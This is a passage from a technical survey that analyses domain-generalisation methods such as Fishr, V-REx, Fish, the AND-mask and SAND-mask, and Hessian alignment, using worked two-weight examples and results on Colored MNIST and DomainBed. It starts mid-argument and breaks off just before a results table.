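This averaging also weakens the penalty's effect on training, because only the newest batch contributes to the derivative, and its contribution is scaled by 1 − γ. Ramé and colleagues compensate by dividing the moving averages by 1 − γ, and state that γ then no longer affects the strength of the penalty. But the division overcorrects, because the penalty squares the differences in variance. For a given difference, the penalty's gradient becomes 1/(1 − γ) times as large as without a moving average, which is 10 times for γ = 0.9 and 100 times for γ = 0.99.

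The last-layer form of Fishr adds little to training time and memory use. On PACS, where the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 14,343 weights, it increased training time by 2.7% and memory use by 0.2%. On DomainNet, a larger dataset with 345 classes, the last layer has 706,905 weights, and the increases were 6.5% and 7.0%.

### From gradient variance to curvature

Ramé and colleagues use the gradient variance as a cheap substitute for the diagonal of the Hessian. Four approximations connect the two.

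The first step replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix. To compute this matrix, one takes the gradient of each possible label's log-probability for each input and multiplies the gradient's entries together in pairs, which gives one product for every pair of weights. One then averages these products over the labels, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, and sums the results over the inputs. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain why this step is sound. For the usual classification loss, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian except for a part due to the curvature of the network's raw outputs, and that part shrinks as the model fits the data better. It is zero for the last layer's weights, because the outputs are linear in them.

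The second approximation, which is disputed, uses the training labels instead of labels drawn from the model. The result is called the empirical Fisher matrix. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) warned that it is much less useful than the true Fisher matrix as a measure of curvature. Kunstner and colleagues argue that it approaches the true Fisher matrix only at a minimum, and only if the model can represent the true probabilities of the labels and has enough data for its size. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly doesn't have enough data for its size. Its per-example gradients are close to zero, and so is the empirical Fisher matrix, but the Hessian generally is not. Good accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a model can represent the true probabilities. In their logistic-regression examples, the approximation worked for a model with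 73% accuracy and failed for models with at least 85%.

The third approximation replaces the empirical Fisher matrix with the covariance of the gradients. Apart from a constant factor, the two matrices differ by the outer product of the domain's average gradient with itself, so they are equal up to that factor where the average gradient is zero. At a minimum of the pooled loss, the domains' average gradients cancel when combined, but each may be nonzero, so the two matrices may still differ within a domain.

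We can see what can go wrong by looking at a single weight, the bias, which is a constant added to the class score. If the model predicts class 1 with the same probability for every example, the gradient with respect to the bias is ŷ − y for each example.

| Predicted probability | Actual share of class 1 | Hessian and true Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
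| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

All three quantities are equal if the predictions match the actual label frequencies. Otherwise, the curvature stays at 0.09 because it depends only on the predictions, while the other two change with the labels.

The fourth approximation keeps only the diagonal of the gradient covariance matrix. Suppose the gradients of two weights each have a variance of 1 in both domains, but their correlation is 0.9 in the first domain and −0.9 in the second. The diagonals match, so the penalty is zero. If these matrices were the Hessians, the curvature along the direction that changes both weights equally would be 1.9 in the first domain and 0.1 in the second, and the inconsistency score would be 19ε. Fishr therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, as the AND-mask does.

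The approximation also has some support. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) argues that the gradient covariance is close to the Hessian late in training, when the weights are near their true values. Ramé and colleagues cite *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) as evidence that the true and empirical Fisher matrices have the same structure up to a constant factor, but concede that the step is "not fully justified theoretically" and requires strong assumptions. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) rejects the Fisher argument for any classifier with finite weights, but reports a robust positive, though nonlinear, relation between the gradient covariance and the Hessian.

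Fishr needs the relation between gradient variance and curvature to be the same in every domain, but the two don't have to be equal. They could differ by a constant factor or be related nonlinearly. Differences in the labels break this condition. If the first two rows of the table were two domains, their curvatures would be equal, but their gradient variances would be 0.09 and 0.

### What the measured cosines leave open

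Ramé and colleagues supported the approximation by training an ordinary network on Colored MNIST and comparing the diagonal of its Hessian with its gradient variances. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.99999 in the last layer and above 0.996 over all weights, in both training domains.

The cosine compares only directions, but size matters here. Colour matches the label for 90% of the digits in one training domain and 80% in the other. A model trained on both domains that uses only colour would predict the label that goes with the colour with probability 0.85. The curvature in the bias is then 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 in both domains, because both colours are equally common in each. The gradient variance is higher in the second domain (0.1625, compared with 0.0925 in the first) because the model makes more errors there.

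Nearly the same ratios hold for the other weights in this model's last layer. Within each domain, the variances are therefore nearly proportional to the curvatures, with a cosine close to 1, but only the variances differ between domains. Exact Hessian matching in the last layer would not detect this model's reliance on colour, but Fishr does because the gradient variance depends on the labels.

Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing a single label per input from the model gives an estimate of the true Fisher matrix with as little computation as the empirical one requires. Using this more accurate measure of curvature in Fishr would remove the information that exposes the shortcut in this example.

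### A gap between the losses

Ramé and colleagues also extend the inconsistency score. Parascandolo and colleagues had derived its simple form for two domains that both have zero loss at the weights θ*. If the losses there can differ, and the Hessians are diagonal, the score becomes

I_ε(θ*) = max over (A, B) of [ L_B(θ*) − L_A(θ*) + ε · max_i λ_i^B / λ_i^A ].

With losses of 0.1 on A and 0.3 on B, a largest curvature ratio of 4 and ε = 0.01, the score is 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24. The formula holds for small ε if both losses are quadratic around a shared minimum. Fishr alone does not ensure a shared minimum, because it ignores the domains' average gradients. The gap in losses also contributes heavily to the score, because only the curvature term shrinks with ε.

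Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, had already proposed to penalise this gap directly. Their method, V-REx, minimises

Σ_e L_e(θ) + β · Var(L_1, …, L_m),

where β sets how much equal losses count. In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in both domains. Its loss is 0.562 in each if it predicts with a probability of 0.75. The colour model has lower losses of 0.336 and 0.509, but they are unequal. If the variance is the mean squared distance from the average, V-REx prefers the shape model to the colour model once β exceeds about 37.

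Krueger and colleagues proved that a linear model with exactly equal losses across the training domains must use the true causes of the label, if those domains include three different interventions on every input variable and the noise is uniform. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) found the theory behind V-REx insufficient and proposed a slightly different penalty, with a rule for tuning its strength, in *Risk Variance Penalization*.

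Fishr contains a version of V-REx. The gradient for the bias is ŷ − y, so if the average gradient is not subtracted, its variance is the mean of (ŷ − y)², which is the domain's mean squared error. Matching the bias term across domains therefore matches squared errors, just as V-REx matches losses. In the colour model, the average gradient for the bias is zero, so the variances of 0.0925 and 0.1625 are also the mean squared errors.

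For the weight on feature k, the corresponding quantity is the mean of (ŷ − y)² · z_k², which counts errors more heavily on examples where the feature is strong. Ramé and colleagues call Fishr a "feature-adaptive version of V-REx" and explain that, for features that are either 0 or 1, it matches errors across domains within the group of examples that share a feature. More precisely, it matches the group's error multiplied by its share of the domain. If a feature is active in 20% of one domain and 40% of another, and the squared error is 0.1 in both groups, the matched quantities are 0.02 and 0.04. The penalty therefore favours equal errors and features that are equally common in both domains.

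Matching losses worsens predictions when some domains are inherently harder than others. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at one hospital and 30% at another, and a model predicts the correct diagnosis with probability p at both. Its mean squared errors differ by 0.2 · (2p − 1), which is zero only at p = 0.5, where the predictions are useless. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx does poorly on linear problems of this kind, where IRM succeeds. The bias term exposes Fishr to the same problem.

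### Two training domains and a reversed test

Ramé and colleagues tested Fishr on Colored MNIST with the code and settings Arjovsky and colleagues used for IRM, changing only the penalty. The three-layer network trains normally for 190 epochs (passes through the data), and then λ jumps to about 91,000 for the remaining 311. In the test domain, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so a model that uses only colour would score 10%. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs, and includes a test on grey digits.

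| Method | Training | Test, colours reversed | Test, grey digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.4 | 14.0 | 71.0 |
| IRM | 71.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Fishr, last layer only | 71.0 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Fishr, all but the last layer | 65.6 | 73.8 | 70.0 |

The ordinary network does at least as well on grey digits as any other network. It has learned the shapes, but colour outweighs them whenever the digits are coloured.

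A network that ignored colour would be about equally accurate in all three columns. By this standard, Fishr on all weights and Fishr on the last layer come closest to ignoring colour. The highest test accuracy, 73.8%, comes from a less invariant model. The last network in the table is less accurate in training than on grey digits and more accurate on the reversed test, so it seems to use colour in the opposite direction, which helps only because the test reverses the colours.

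The settings also limit the comparison, because Arjovsky and colleagues chose them from 50 random trials with IRM, and a λ that suits IRM's penalty may not suit penalties on a different scale. Krueger and colleagues, who used the same settings for V-REx, note that some results in their table came from tuning on the test set. In their runs, V-REx scored 68.7%, less than one percentage point below Fishr on the last layer.

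Ramé and colleagues measured how far the two training domains still differed after training. Compared with ordinary training, Fishr reduced the squared distance between the gradient variances from 1.6 to 0.00004, the gap between the losses from about 0.1 to 0.002, and the squared distance between the Hessian diagonals from 0.29 to 0.00027. The Hessians remained large with Fishr, whereas ordinary training ended in a flat region, so the smaller distance between them does not simply reflect flatter losses. However, Ramé and colleagues did not take the same measurements for V-REx, which equalises losses across domains, so one cannot tell whether equal losses alone would have brought the Hessians together.

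Fishr also solved the toy problem with four binary features, matching Fish's accuracy. On the crucial input, where only the invariant feature is active, Fishr's published weights give a positive score of 1.4, much further from the decision threshold than Fish's score.

### How much of the effect is loss matching?

On Colored MNIST, most of Fishr's benefit probably comes from matching risks across domains, as V-REx does. When Ramé and colleagues removed the wrong labels, V-REx and last-layer Fishr had identical average test accuracies, 95.3% with reversed colours and 94.1% on grey digits. With reversed colours, ordinary training reached 91.8% and IRM 82.2%. When the wrong labels were kept, Fishr led V-REx by a few points, but the settings had not been tuned for either method.

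Other evidence comes from DomainBed, a benchmark suite that gives every method the same networks and number of trials. Its version of Colored MNIST uses a different network and much smaller batches. Ramé and colleagues added a moving average to V-REx as well, which makes the comparison fairer. The figures below are percentage accuracies on the reversed-colour domain, with settings chosen on data from that domain.

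| Method | Without moving average | With moving average |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 55.2 | 59.9 |
| Fishr | 34.0 | 58.9 |

With the moving average, the two methods again perform about equally. When Ramé and colleagues chose the settings on the training domains instead, both stayed at about 10%, as did ordinary training.

Ramé and colleagues attribute Fishr's large gain from the moving average to less noisy estimates in small batches. The overcorrection described above could also explain the gain, because it makes the penalty 10 to 100 times stronger. In the earlier test with two training domains, Fishr worked without a moving average, but with batches of 25,000 and a λ about nine times the largest value in DomainBed's search range. A run with the moving average and a proper correction would separate the two explanations.

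Loss matching does not explain the results on OfficeHome, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles. V-REx scored 65.7% without a moving average and 65.5% with one, both below the 66.4% of ordinary training, while Fishr scored 67.5% and 68.2% respectively. Fishr's other terms must therefore contribute something. They may help because they depend on the size of the features, which could push the network towards features that look similar in photographs and drawings, but Ramé and colleagues did not test this.

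### Which parts of the method matter?

The approximations that drop information seem to do little harm on Colored MNIST. In the last layer, matching the full covariance matrix gave 69.1% on the reversed test, and matching only the diagonal gave 69.5%. Leaving the average gradient in the variance also gave 69.5%. Ramé and colleagues conclude that subtracting the average hardly matters, but in the version that leaves out the last layer, test accuracy fell from 73.8% to 69.1%. That drop is not necessarily a loss, because the 73.8% came from using colour in reverse.

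The Fishr paper also compares matching gradient variances with matching gradient averages by implementing IGA in the same code as Fishr, so both penalties use the same layer, warm-up and moving average. The table shows DomainBed accuracies in per cent, with settings chosen on the test domain. Each figure is an average over the possible choices of test domain.

| Penalty on the last layer | OfficeHome, IGA | OfficeHome, Fishr | Colored MNIST, IGA | Colored MNIST, Fishr |
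|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | 67.2 | 67.5 | 58.3 | 58.6 |
| With warm-up | 67.0 | 67.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| With warm-up and moving average | 67.2 | 68.2 | 65.2 | 68.8 |

Without the moving average, matching variances beats matching averages by at most 0.6 points. The choice of layer matters far more on OfficeHome. IGA scored 56.9% when its penalty was applied to all layers, almost ten points below ordinary training, and restricting the penalty to the last layer added 10.3 points. Ramé and colleagues suggest that the early layers must be able to adapt to each style's pixels. They could not run the same comparison for Fishr because it would need too much memory.

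Warm-up had little effect in either case, but it bears on another argument for Fishr, about the course of training rather than its end. The Fisher matrix shares its non-zero eigenvalues with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how training on one example changes the network's output on another. Ramé and colleagues argue that similar eigenvalues across domains would keep the network from learning a different shortcut in each domain at a different speed. But the penalty is off during warm-up, so it can't prevent the shortcuts that a network learns first.

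Fishr matches only gradient variances and IGA matches only average gradients, so Ramé and colleagues also combined the two penalties. The combination scored 70.7% on Colored MNIST, compared with 68.8% for Fishr alone. On OfficeHome the scores were 68.3% and 68.2%, a difference well within the variation between the three repetitions.

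## When do domains agree on a feature that will fail?

Domains agree on a spurious feature when it predicts the label in the same direction in all of them, even if it is more reliable in some than in others. Colour in Colored MNIST is such a feature, so the gradients from both training domains push the model towards using it. Reducing the problem to two weights makes it possible to calculate what each of the four methods does.

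### A problem with two weights

The model is a logistic regression with two inputs, shape s and colour c, and no intercept. The inputs and the label y are each +1 or −1. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both training domains, and colour matches it 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Given the label, shape and colour are independent. In the test domain, colour matches the label only 10% of the time.

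With weights w_s and w_c, the loss on one example is

log(1 + exp(−y · (w_s · s + w_c · c))).

An example's gradient is −e · y · s for the shape weight and −e · y · c for the colour weight, where e is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. When both weights are zero, e is ½ for every example. The average of y · s is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in both domains, so the shape gradient is −0.25 in both. The average of y · c is 0.8 in the first domain and 0.6 in the second, so the colour gradients are −0.40 and −0.30.

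The best model that ignores colour has a shape weight of ln 3 (about 1.10) and assigns 75% probability to the label that goes with the shape. Its average e is 0.375, so the colour gradients there are −0.375 × 0.8 = −0.30 and −0.375 × 0.6 = −0.225. The table compares the two points.

| | Shape, zero weights | Colour, zero weights | Shape, shape-only model | Colour, shape-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
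| Gradient, 90% domain | −0.25 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Gradient, 80% domain | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.225 |
| Share of the inner product | 0.0625 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.0675 |
| Gradient variance, 90% domain | 0.1875 | 0.09 | 0.1875 | 0.0975 |
| Gradient variance, 80% domain | 0.1875 | 0.16 | 0.1875 | 0.137 |

Ordinary training ends with a shape weight of ln 3, or about 1.10, and a colour weight of ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73, because colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled data. Since the colour weight is larger, the model follows colour whenever the two features conflict. It is therefore right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test domain.

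### The masks and Fish

When both weights are zero, their gradients are negative in both domains. The AND-mask therefore keeps both gradients, and the SAND-mask with τ = 0.8 passes almost all of the colour gradient.

Starting from the shape-only model doesn't help. The colour gradients still agree there and the shape gradients are zero, so the first masked step changes only the colour weight.

The masks start to act later in training. Colour is less reliable in the 80% domain, so that domain's colour gradient changes sign first, and the mask then stops the colour weight from changing. With small steps on the full data and no momentum, AND-mask training from zero weights stops at a shape weight of 0.90 and a colour weight of 1.34. The SAND-mask with τ = 0.8 reaches the same point more slowly. Colour has less influence than after ordinary training, but the model still follows it whenever colour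 and shape disagree, so the test accuracy is again 10%.

Fish has a different problem. Shi and colleagues take a positive inner product between the domains' gradients as a sign that a step teaches the model features that are invariant across the domains. Here the inner product is positive at zero weights, but colour contributes almost twice as much to it as shape, and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.99. At the shape-only model the cosine is exactly 1, and both gradients point purely towards colour.

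The alignment term doesn't favour shape either. At zero weights, the gradient of the inner product is about (−0.185, −0.219), so increasing the inner product slows the growth of both weights. With α = 0.1, the colour weight grows 1.6% more slowly and the shape weight 1.9% more slowly. Fish therefore ends close to the ordinary solution.

Increasing γ in the raw objective would not solve the problem. The shape-only model scores better than the ordinary solution only if γ exceeds about 3, but zero weights already score better once γ exceeds about 1.8, because the gradients are large when the model has learned nothing.

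### What Fishr's penalty measures here

At zero weights, the gradient variance for colour is 0.09 in one domain and 0.16 in the other, whereas for shape it is 0.1875 in both. Fishr can therefore detect that colour is less reliable in one domain, even though the gradients agree in sign.

To see what the penalty rewards, let A be the average of e over the examples whose colour matches the label, and B the average over the others. In a domain where colour matches with probability p, the variance of the colour gradient is

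V + p(1 − p) · (A + B)²,

where V is the same in both domains. Since p(1 − p) is 0.09 in one and 0.16 in the other, the variances differ by 0.07 · (A + B)². The shape is misleading in a quarter of the examples in each group, which keeps A + B above 0.5 for any finite weights. The gap between the colour variances therefore never closes, and at the shape-only model it is still 0.039. The variances for the shape weight are equal only if the colour weight is zero.

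The shape part of the penalty pushes the colour weight towards zero, while the colour part favours a larger shape weight, which makes the model overconfident. Numerically, the shape weight overtakes the colour weight once λ exceeds about 71. At λ = 1,000, the shape weight is about 2.2 and the colour weight is about 0.8.

| Training | Shape weight | Colour weight | Accuracy with reversed colours |
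|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.10 | 1.73 | 10% |
| AND-mask | 0.90 | 1.34 | 10% |
| SAND-mask, τ = 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.34 | 10% |
| Fish, small α | about 1.10 | about 1.73 | 10% |
| Fishr, λ = 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 75% |

Fishr classifies by shape here, but its penalty would reach zero only without the colour input. A logistic regression can't remove an input, but a neural network can learn features that exclude colour. Shrinking the colour feature to a tenth of its size reduces the colour variances by a factor of 100 and their part of the penalty by a factor of 10,000.

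This result changes if the variance is computed without subtracting the average gradient. Because the inputs are +1 or −1, both entries then equal the domain's mean squared error, and the penalty is zero at the shape-only model. Ramé and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent at convergence because they assume that the average gradients are close to zero there. That assumption fails at the shape-only model, where the average colour gradients are −0.30 and −0.225. It holds if the network has dropped colour from its features, which may be why the two versions performed so similarly in their tests on the last layer.

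### Shortcuts that point in different directions

The AND-mask did well on the spirals because their shortcuts point in random directions in each domain. Fish also succeeded on data whose shortcuts differ between domains. In the toy problem with four binary features, with logistic loss at zero weights, each training domain's spurious feature has a gradient of −0.2 in that domain and zero in the other, so it adds nothing to the inner product of the two domains' gradients. The invariant feature has a gradient of −0.18 in both and adds 0.032. The coloured shapes also have different colours in every training domain. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the same two colours predict the same labels in both training domains.

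Sign agreement can therefore filter out a spurious feature from the start only if the direction of its correlation with the label varies among the training domains. If only the strength varies, sign agreement limits how far the feature's weight can grow, and the limit depends on the domain where the feature is least reliable. If colour matched the label 70% of the time in the second domain instead of 80%, the AND-mask would stop at a shape weight of 0.90 and a colour weight of 0.82. The model would then rely more on shape, whereas a model trained the ordinary way would still rely more on colour. When colour matches the label 90% of the time in the first domain, the AND-mask makes the model favour shape only if colour matches less than about 72% of the time in the second.

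*SAND-mask* (2021) includes a test on the spirals with 16 domains, each used once as the unseen domain. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Settings chosen on training domains | Settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.8 | 94.2 |
| IRM | 54.7 | 89.0 |
| AND-mask | 88.0 | 97.3 |
| SAND-mask | 49.2 | 91.1 |

With settings chosen on the training domains, only the AND-mask is clearly better than chance. Luck probably explains much of the high scores in the last column. In the first column, the SAND-mask's accuracy on single domains ranges from 1.1% to 89.9%. With two classes, an accuracy of 1.1% means the network has learned a rule that is almost perfectly reversed in the unseen domain. If all examples of a class share the same shortcut there, a network that relies on shortcuts will get most of them right or most of them wrong, depending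 on chance. Choosing the best of 20 settings on the test domain then favours networks that happened to get most of them right.

### When domains disagree on a useful feature

Masks can also make the opposite error and block a feature that would generalise. In the two-weight problem, this happens when training uses small batches. Suppose the colour weight is zero and the shape weight has reached 0.9, below its best value of 1.10. The true shape gradient is −0.039 in both domains, but per-example gradients have a standard deviation of 0.43. With 32 examples from each domain, the two estimated shape gradients have opposite signs in about 42% of updates. The colour gradients are much larger, so their signs conflict in only about one update in 8,000. The mask therefore slows learning of shape, the invariant feature, while allowing almost every update to colour, the spurious one.

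More noise in a useful feature makes this worse. When *SAND-mask* tested the AND-mask with noise added to the spiral coordinates, its accuracy fell.

Domains can also disagree on a useful feature even without noise. Suppose the training domains are the 80% domain and one in which colour matches the label only 10% of the time. Their colour gradients at zero weights are −0.30 and +0.40, so a mask leaves the colour weight unchanged. But if the unseen domain is the 90% one, colour is its best predictor. The training data don't show how colour will correlate with the label in the new domain, so ignoring colour is cautious but not necessarily most accurate.

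### Colored MNIST with three domains

DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST contains this case. It has three domains, in which colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, and each serves once as the unseen domain. The two-weight problem predicts the results of ordinary training fairly well. Colour matches the label in 45% of the pooled training data when the 90% domain is unseen, and in 50% when the 80% domain is unseen. In both cases colour is almost useless in training, so the model learns shape and should reach 75% accuracy. Both training domains favour colour only when the 10% domain is unseen.

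The table shows percentage accuracies from *SAND-mask* (2021) and Ramé and colleagues (2022), with settings chosen using data from the unseen domain.

| Method | 90% domain unseen | 80% domain unseen | 10% domain unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-weight problem, ordinary training | 75 | 75 | 10 |
| Ordinary training | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 |
| AND-mask | 71.9 | 73.6 | 30.2 |
| SAND-mask | 79.9 | 75.9 | 31.6 |
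| Fishr | 74.1 | 73.3 | 58.9 |

In the hard case, where the 10% domain is unseen, the two masks are at most three percentage points better than ordinary training. Both masks and ordinary training do worse than guessing, which would be right about half the time. Fishr does much better but is still well below the 75% that a model using only shape could reach. IRM, which Ramé and colleagues list for comparison, scores 58.5%, almost the same as Fishr.

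Masks can help little on this benchmark, because averaging already cancels most of the colour gradient except when the signs agree, and then a mask lets it through as well. This is hard to avoid with two equally large domains. If colour points in opposite directions, it matches the label less than half the time in one domain, and so less than 75% of the time overall. Shape is then at least as good a predictor, and ordinary training follows it too. A mask can help more with three equally large training domains in which colour matches the label 95%, 95% and 45% of the time. Colour then matches 78% of the time overall, so ordinary training would follow it, but a unanimous mask would block it from the start.

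The SAND-mask averages 62.3% on Colored MNIST, compared with 57.8% for ordinary training, and *SAND-mask* presents this benchmark as its main success. But most of the gain comes from the two easier cases. The SAND-mask scored 79.9% on the 90% domain, which is more than shape alone can achieve, so the network was probably using colour there, in the direction that happened to help. The standard error is also large, at 3.8 points. When the settings were chosen on the training domains instead, the SAND-mask scored 72.0% on that domain, about the same as ordinary training at 71.7%.

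For Fish, Ramé and colleagues had only the average score, 61.8%. If Fish scored no more than 75% in each of the easier cases, it must have scored at least 35% in the hard one. But if it used colour, as the SAND-mask seems to have done, its score in the hard case could be lower.

With settings chosen by accuracy on the training domains, the masks score only about 10% in the hard case, like ordinary training and Fishr. Ramé and colleagues point out that this selection rule can favour the wrong model, because colour predicts the label better than shape in the training domains. In the two-weight problem, a model that follows colour scores 85% on data from those domains and one that follows shape scores 75%, so the rule would reject the better model even if training had found it.

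The hard case also shows why Fishr needs its moving average. At zero weights, the colour variances differ by 0.07, but with 32 examples per domain, sampling noise gives this difference a standard deviation of about 0.06. The average colour gradients, which IGA compares, differ by 0.10, and the standard deviation of that difference is about 0.09. The 90% and 80% domains are therefore barely distinguishable from a single batch. The accuracies of the two penalties on the last layer fit this explanation, although for Fishr the moving average also strengthens the penalty.

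| Penalty | IGA, 10% domain unseen | Fishr, 10% domain unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | 29.3 | 29.5 |
| With warm-up | 31.8 | 34.0 |
| With warm-up and moving average | 50.0 | 58.9 |

Using both penalties together raised the accuracy to 66.3%, the highest that Ramé and colleagues report for this case.

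## Which part of the gradient should be aligned, and when?

The masks and Fish act on each domain's average gradient, whereas Fishr uses gradient variances as a substitute for curvature. Other work has tried to separate the effects of averages and curvature, and to find out when during training the domains need to agree.

### Discarding conflicts

*Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery* (Mansilla et al., 2021) compares three ways to handle conflicts between domain gradients. Agr-Sum adds up the gradients in entries where all their signs agree and sets every other entry to zero, so apart from scale it is the AND-mask at τ = 1. Agr-Rand fills the conflicting entries with zero-mean random noise instead, so that no weight stays frozen. The standard deviation of the noise is the average size of the entries that agree. PCGrad, which comes from multi-task learning, changes two gradients only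 if their inner product is negative, in which case it removes from each the part that points against the other.

For the gradients (0.9, 0.4) and (−0.7, 0.3), ordinary summing gives (0.2, 0.7) and Agr-Sum gives (0, 0.7). Agr-Rand also gives 0.7 for the second entry, but draws the first at random with a standard deviation of 0.7. PCGrad gives about (0.06, 1.17).

Mansilla and colleagues trained AlexNet, a 2012 image network, 20 times for each unseen domain. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. VLCS consists of photographs from four collections.

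| Data | Ordinary training | Agr-Sum | Agr-Rand | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 63.9 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 63.8 |
| OfficeHome | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| VLCS | 70.7 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 71.0 |

Agr-Sum's gains were statistically significant for three of the four unseen domains in each of PACS and OfficeHome, but on VLCS it was significantly worse for one domain. Agr-Rand did almost as well, which suggests that the benefit comes from discarding the conflicting average rather than from keeping the weight fixed. PCGrad may have had no effect because it compares whole gradients. The gradients (0.9, 0.4) and (−0.1, 0.5) conflict in the first weight, but their inner product is 0.11, so PCGrad would leave them unchanged.

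A mask can also help by filtering out noise unrelated to domains. To check this, Mansilla and colleagues applied the same rules to three batches from a single domain, which they chose at random at each step. For three of the four PACS domains, Agr-Sum and Agr-Rand did better with batches from different domains. This suggests that disagreement between domains matters, but the control also changed the data, since each step used data from only one domain. Splitting a mixed batch into three random parts would have avoided this.

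### A bound based on curvature

Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, studied when a classifier that does well in one domain also does well in another. They used the *transfer measure*, which one of them, Guojun Zhang, had introduced with other colleagues in 2021. Take all the classifier weights θ whose loss on domain A is within ε of its minimum. For each, compute how far the loss on domain B lies above its own minimum, and subtract the same quantity for A. The transfer measure is the largest result:

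T(A→B) = max over θ of [(L_B(θ) − min L_B) − (L_A(θ) − min L_A)].

The bound on this measure rests on two assumptions. Both domains must have the same best classifier, and both losses must be strongly convex, so that they rise by at least μ/2 times the squared distance from the minimum. All the weights in question then lie within √δ of the minimum, where δ = 2ε/μ. Both gradients are zero at the minimum, so near it the two losses can differ only through their curvature:

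T(A→B) ≤ ½ · δ · ‖H_B − H_A‖ + smaller terms.

The norm is the largest difference in curvature along any direction. (The published theorem has δ² instead of δ, because the proof treats δ as the distance when it is the squared distance.)

In the earlier example with curvatures (0.05, 1) and (1, 0.05), μ is 0.05. With ε = 0.01, δ is 0.4 and the bound is ½ × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.19, which equals the exact transfer measure. The inconsistency score was 0.2, slightly higher because it does not subtract the 0.01 by which A's own loss has risen. Unlike the simple formula for that score, the bound does not need diagonal Hessians.

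Hemati and colleagues apply the bound only to the last layer, where the usual classification loss is convex. Without a penalty on large weights, the loss is not strongly convex, because adding the same amount to every class score does not change it. A typical penalty gives a μ of about 0.0001. With ε = 0.01, δ would be 200, which is far too large for an approximation that holds only near the minimum. The bound also requires the unseen domain's Hessian, which is not available during training, so the method matches the Hessians of the training domains with each other and relies on the unseen domain being similar.

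### Two estimates of the Hessian

Hemati and colleagues propose two methods. Both add one penalty for differences between the domain gradients and another for differences in curvature, but they estimate curvature differently.

*HGP*, short for Hessian-gradient product, multiplies each domain's Hessian by its gradient and matches the results. It never computes the Hessian itself, because

H · g = ‖g‖ · ∇‖g‖,

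which takes only one more round of differentiation than the gradient. However, at a shared minimum the gradients are zero, and so is the product, whatever the curvatures are.

The other method, *Hutchinson*, estimates the diagonal of the Hessian. It draws a vector r whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, computes H · r, and multiplies the result by r entry by entry. For a Hessian of two weights with 2 and 3 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, r = (1, 1) gives (3, 4) and r = (1, −1) gives (1, 2). Averaging these results cancels the off-diagonal entries and leaves the diagonal, (2, 3). Hemati and colleagues average over 100 such vectors per domain. On Colored MNIST, Hutchinson took about four times as long as ordinary training, and HGP took 2.6 times as long.

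### What the older methods match

For the last layer, the quantities that each penalty compares can be written out exactly. With two classes, the entries of the gradient are the prediction error ŷ − y and that error multiplied by each feature. The entries of the Hessian are ŷ(1 − ŷ) and that term multiplied by each feature and by each product of two features. Hemati and colleagues use these expressions to classify earlier methods.

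| Method | What it matches across domains |
|---|---|
| V-REx | loss |
| IGA and Fish | error, alone and weighted by features |
| Fishr | squared error, alone and weighted by features |
| CORAL | features and their covariances |
| HGP and Hutchinson | error as for IGA, plus part of the Hessian |

CORAL, a method from 2016, matches feature covariances across domains rather than gradients. Hemati and colleagues attribute its success to approximate Hessian matching, because the Hessian contains the same products of features, weighted by ŷ(1 − ŷ). This weight is 0.25 at 50% confidence and about 0.01 at 99%, so Hessian matching depends mostly on uncertain examples.

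They also argue that curvature stays informative late in training, when the gradients have vanished. That is true if the errors on different examples cancel, as they can with the wrong labels in Colored MNIST. But if the network predicts every training label with 99% confidence, each example has an error of size 0.01 and a ŷ(1 − ŷ) of 0.0099, so the gradient and the Hessian shrink together.

### Results by type of shift

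To test correlation shift, Hemati and colleagues ran Colored MNIST with the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned for IRM. With reversed colours, HGP reached 69.4% accuracy, almost the same as last-layer Fishr. Hutchinson reached 74.0%, close to the 75% possible from shape alone, but its training accuracy was only 61.7%. This suggests that the network uses colour in reverse, as with Fishr on all but the last layer.

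They then added label shift by taking 95% of the examples in each training domain from one class. Accuracy with reversed colours fell to 47.7% for Hutchinson, 35.5% for Fishr, 35.1% for V-REx and 30.0% for HGP, compared with 16.7% for ordinary training. Even Hutchinson did worse than guessing. The Hessians of the two domains also stayed much further apart than without label shift. Some of this distance is unavoidable, because the domains contain different digits, whose features differ even if the network ignores colour.

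The diversity-shift experiments used the DomainBed benchmark. The table shows average accuracy (%) across VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet for three ways of choosing the settings.

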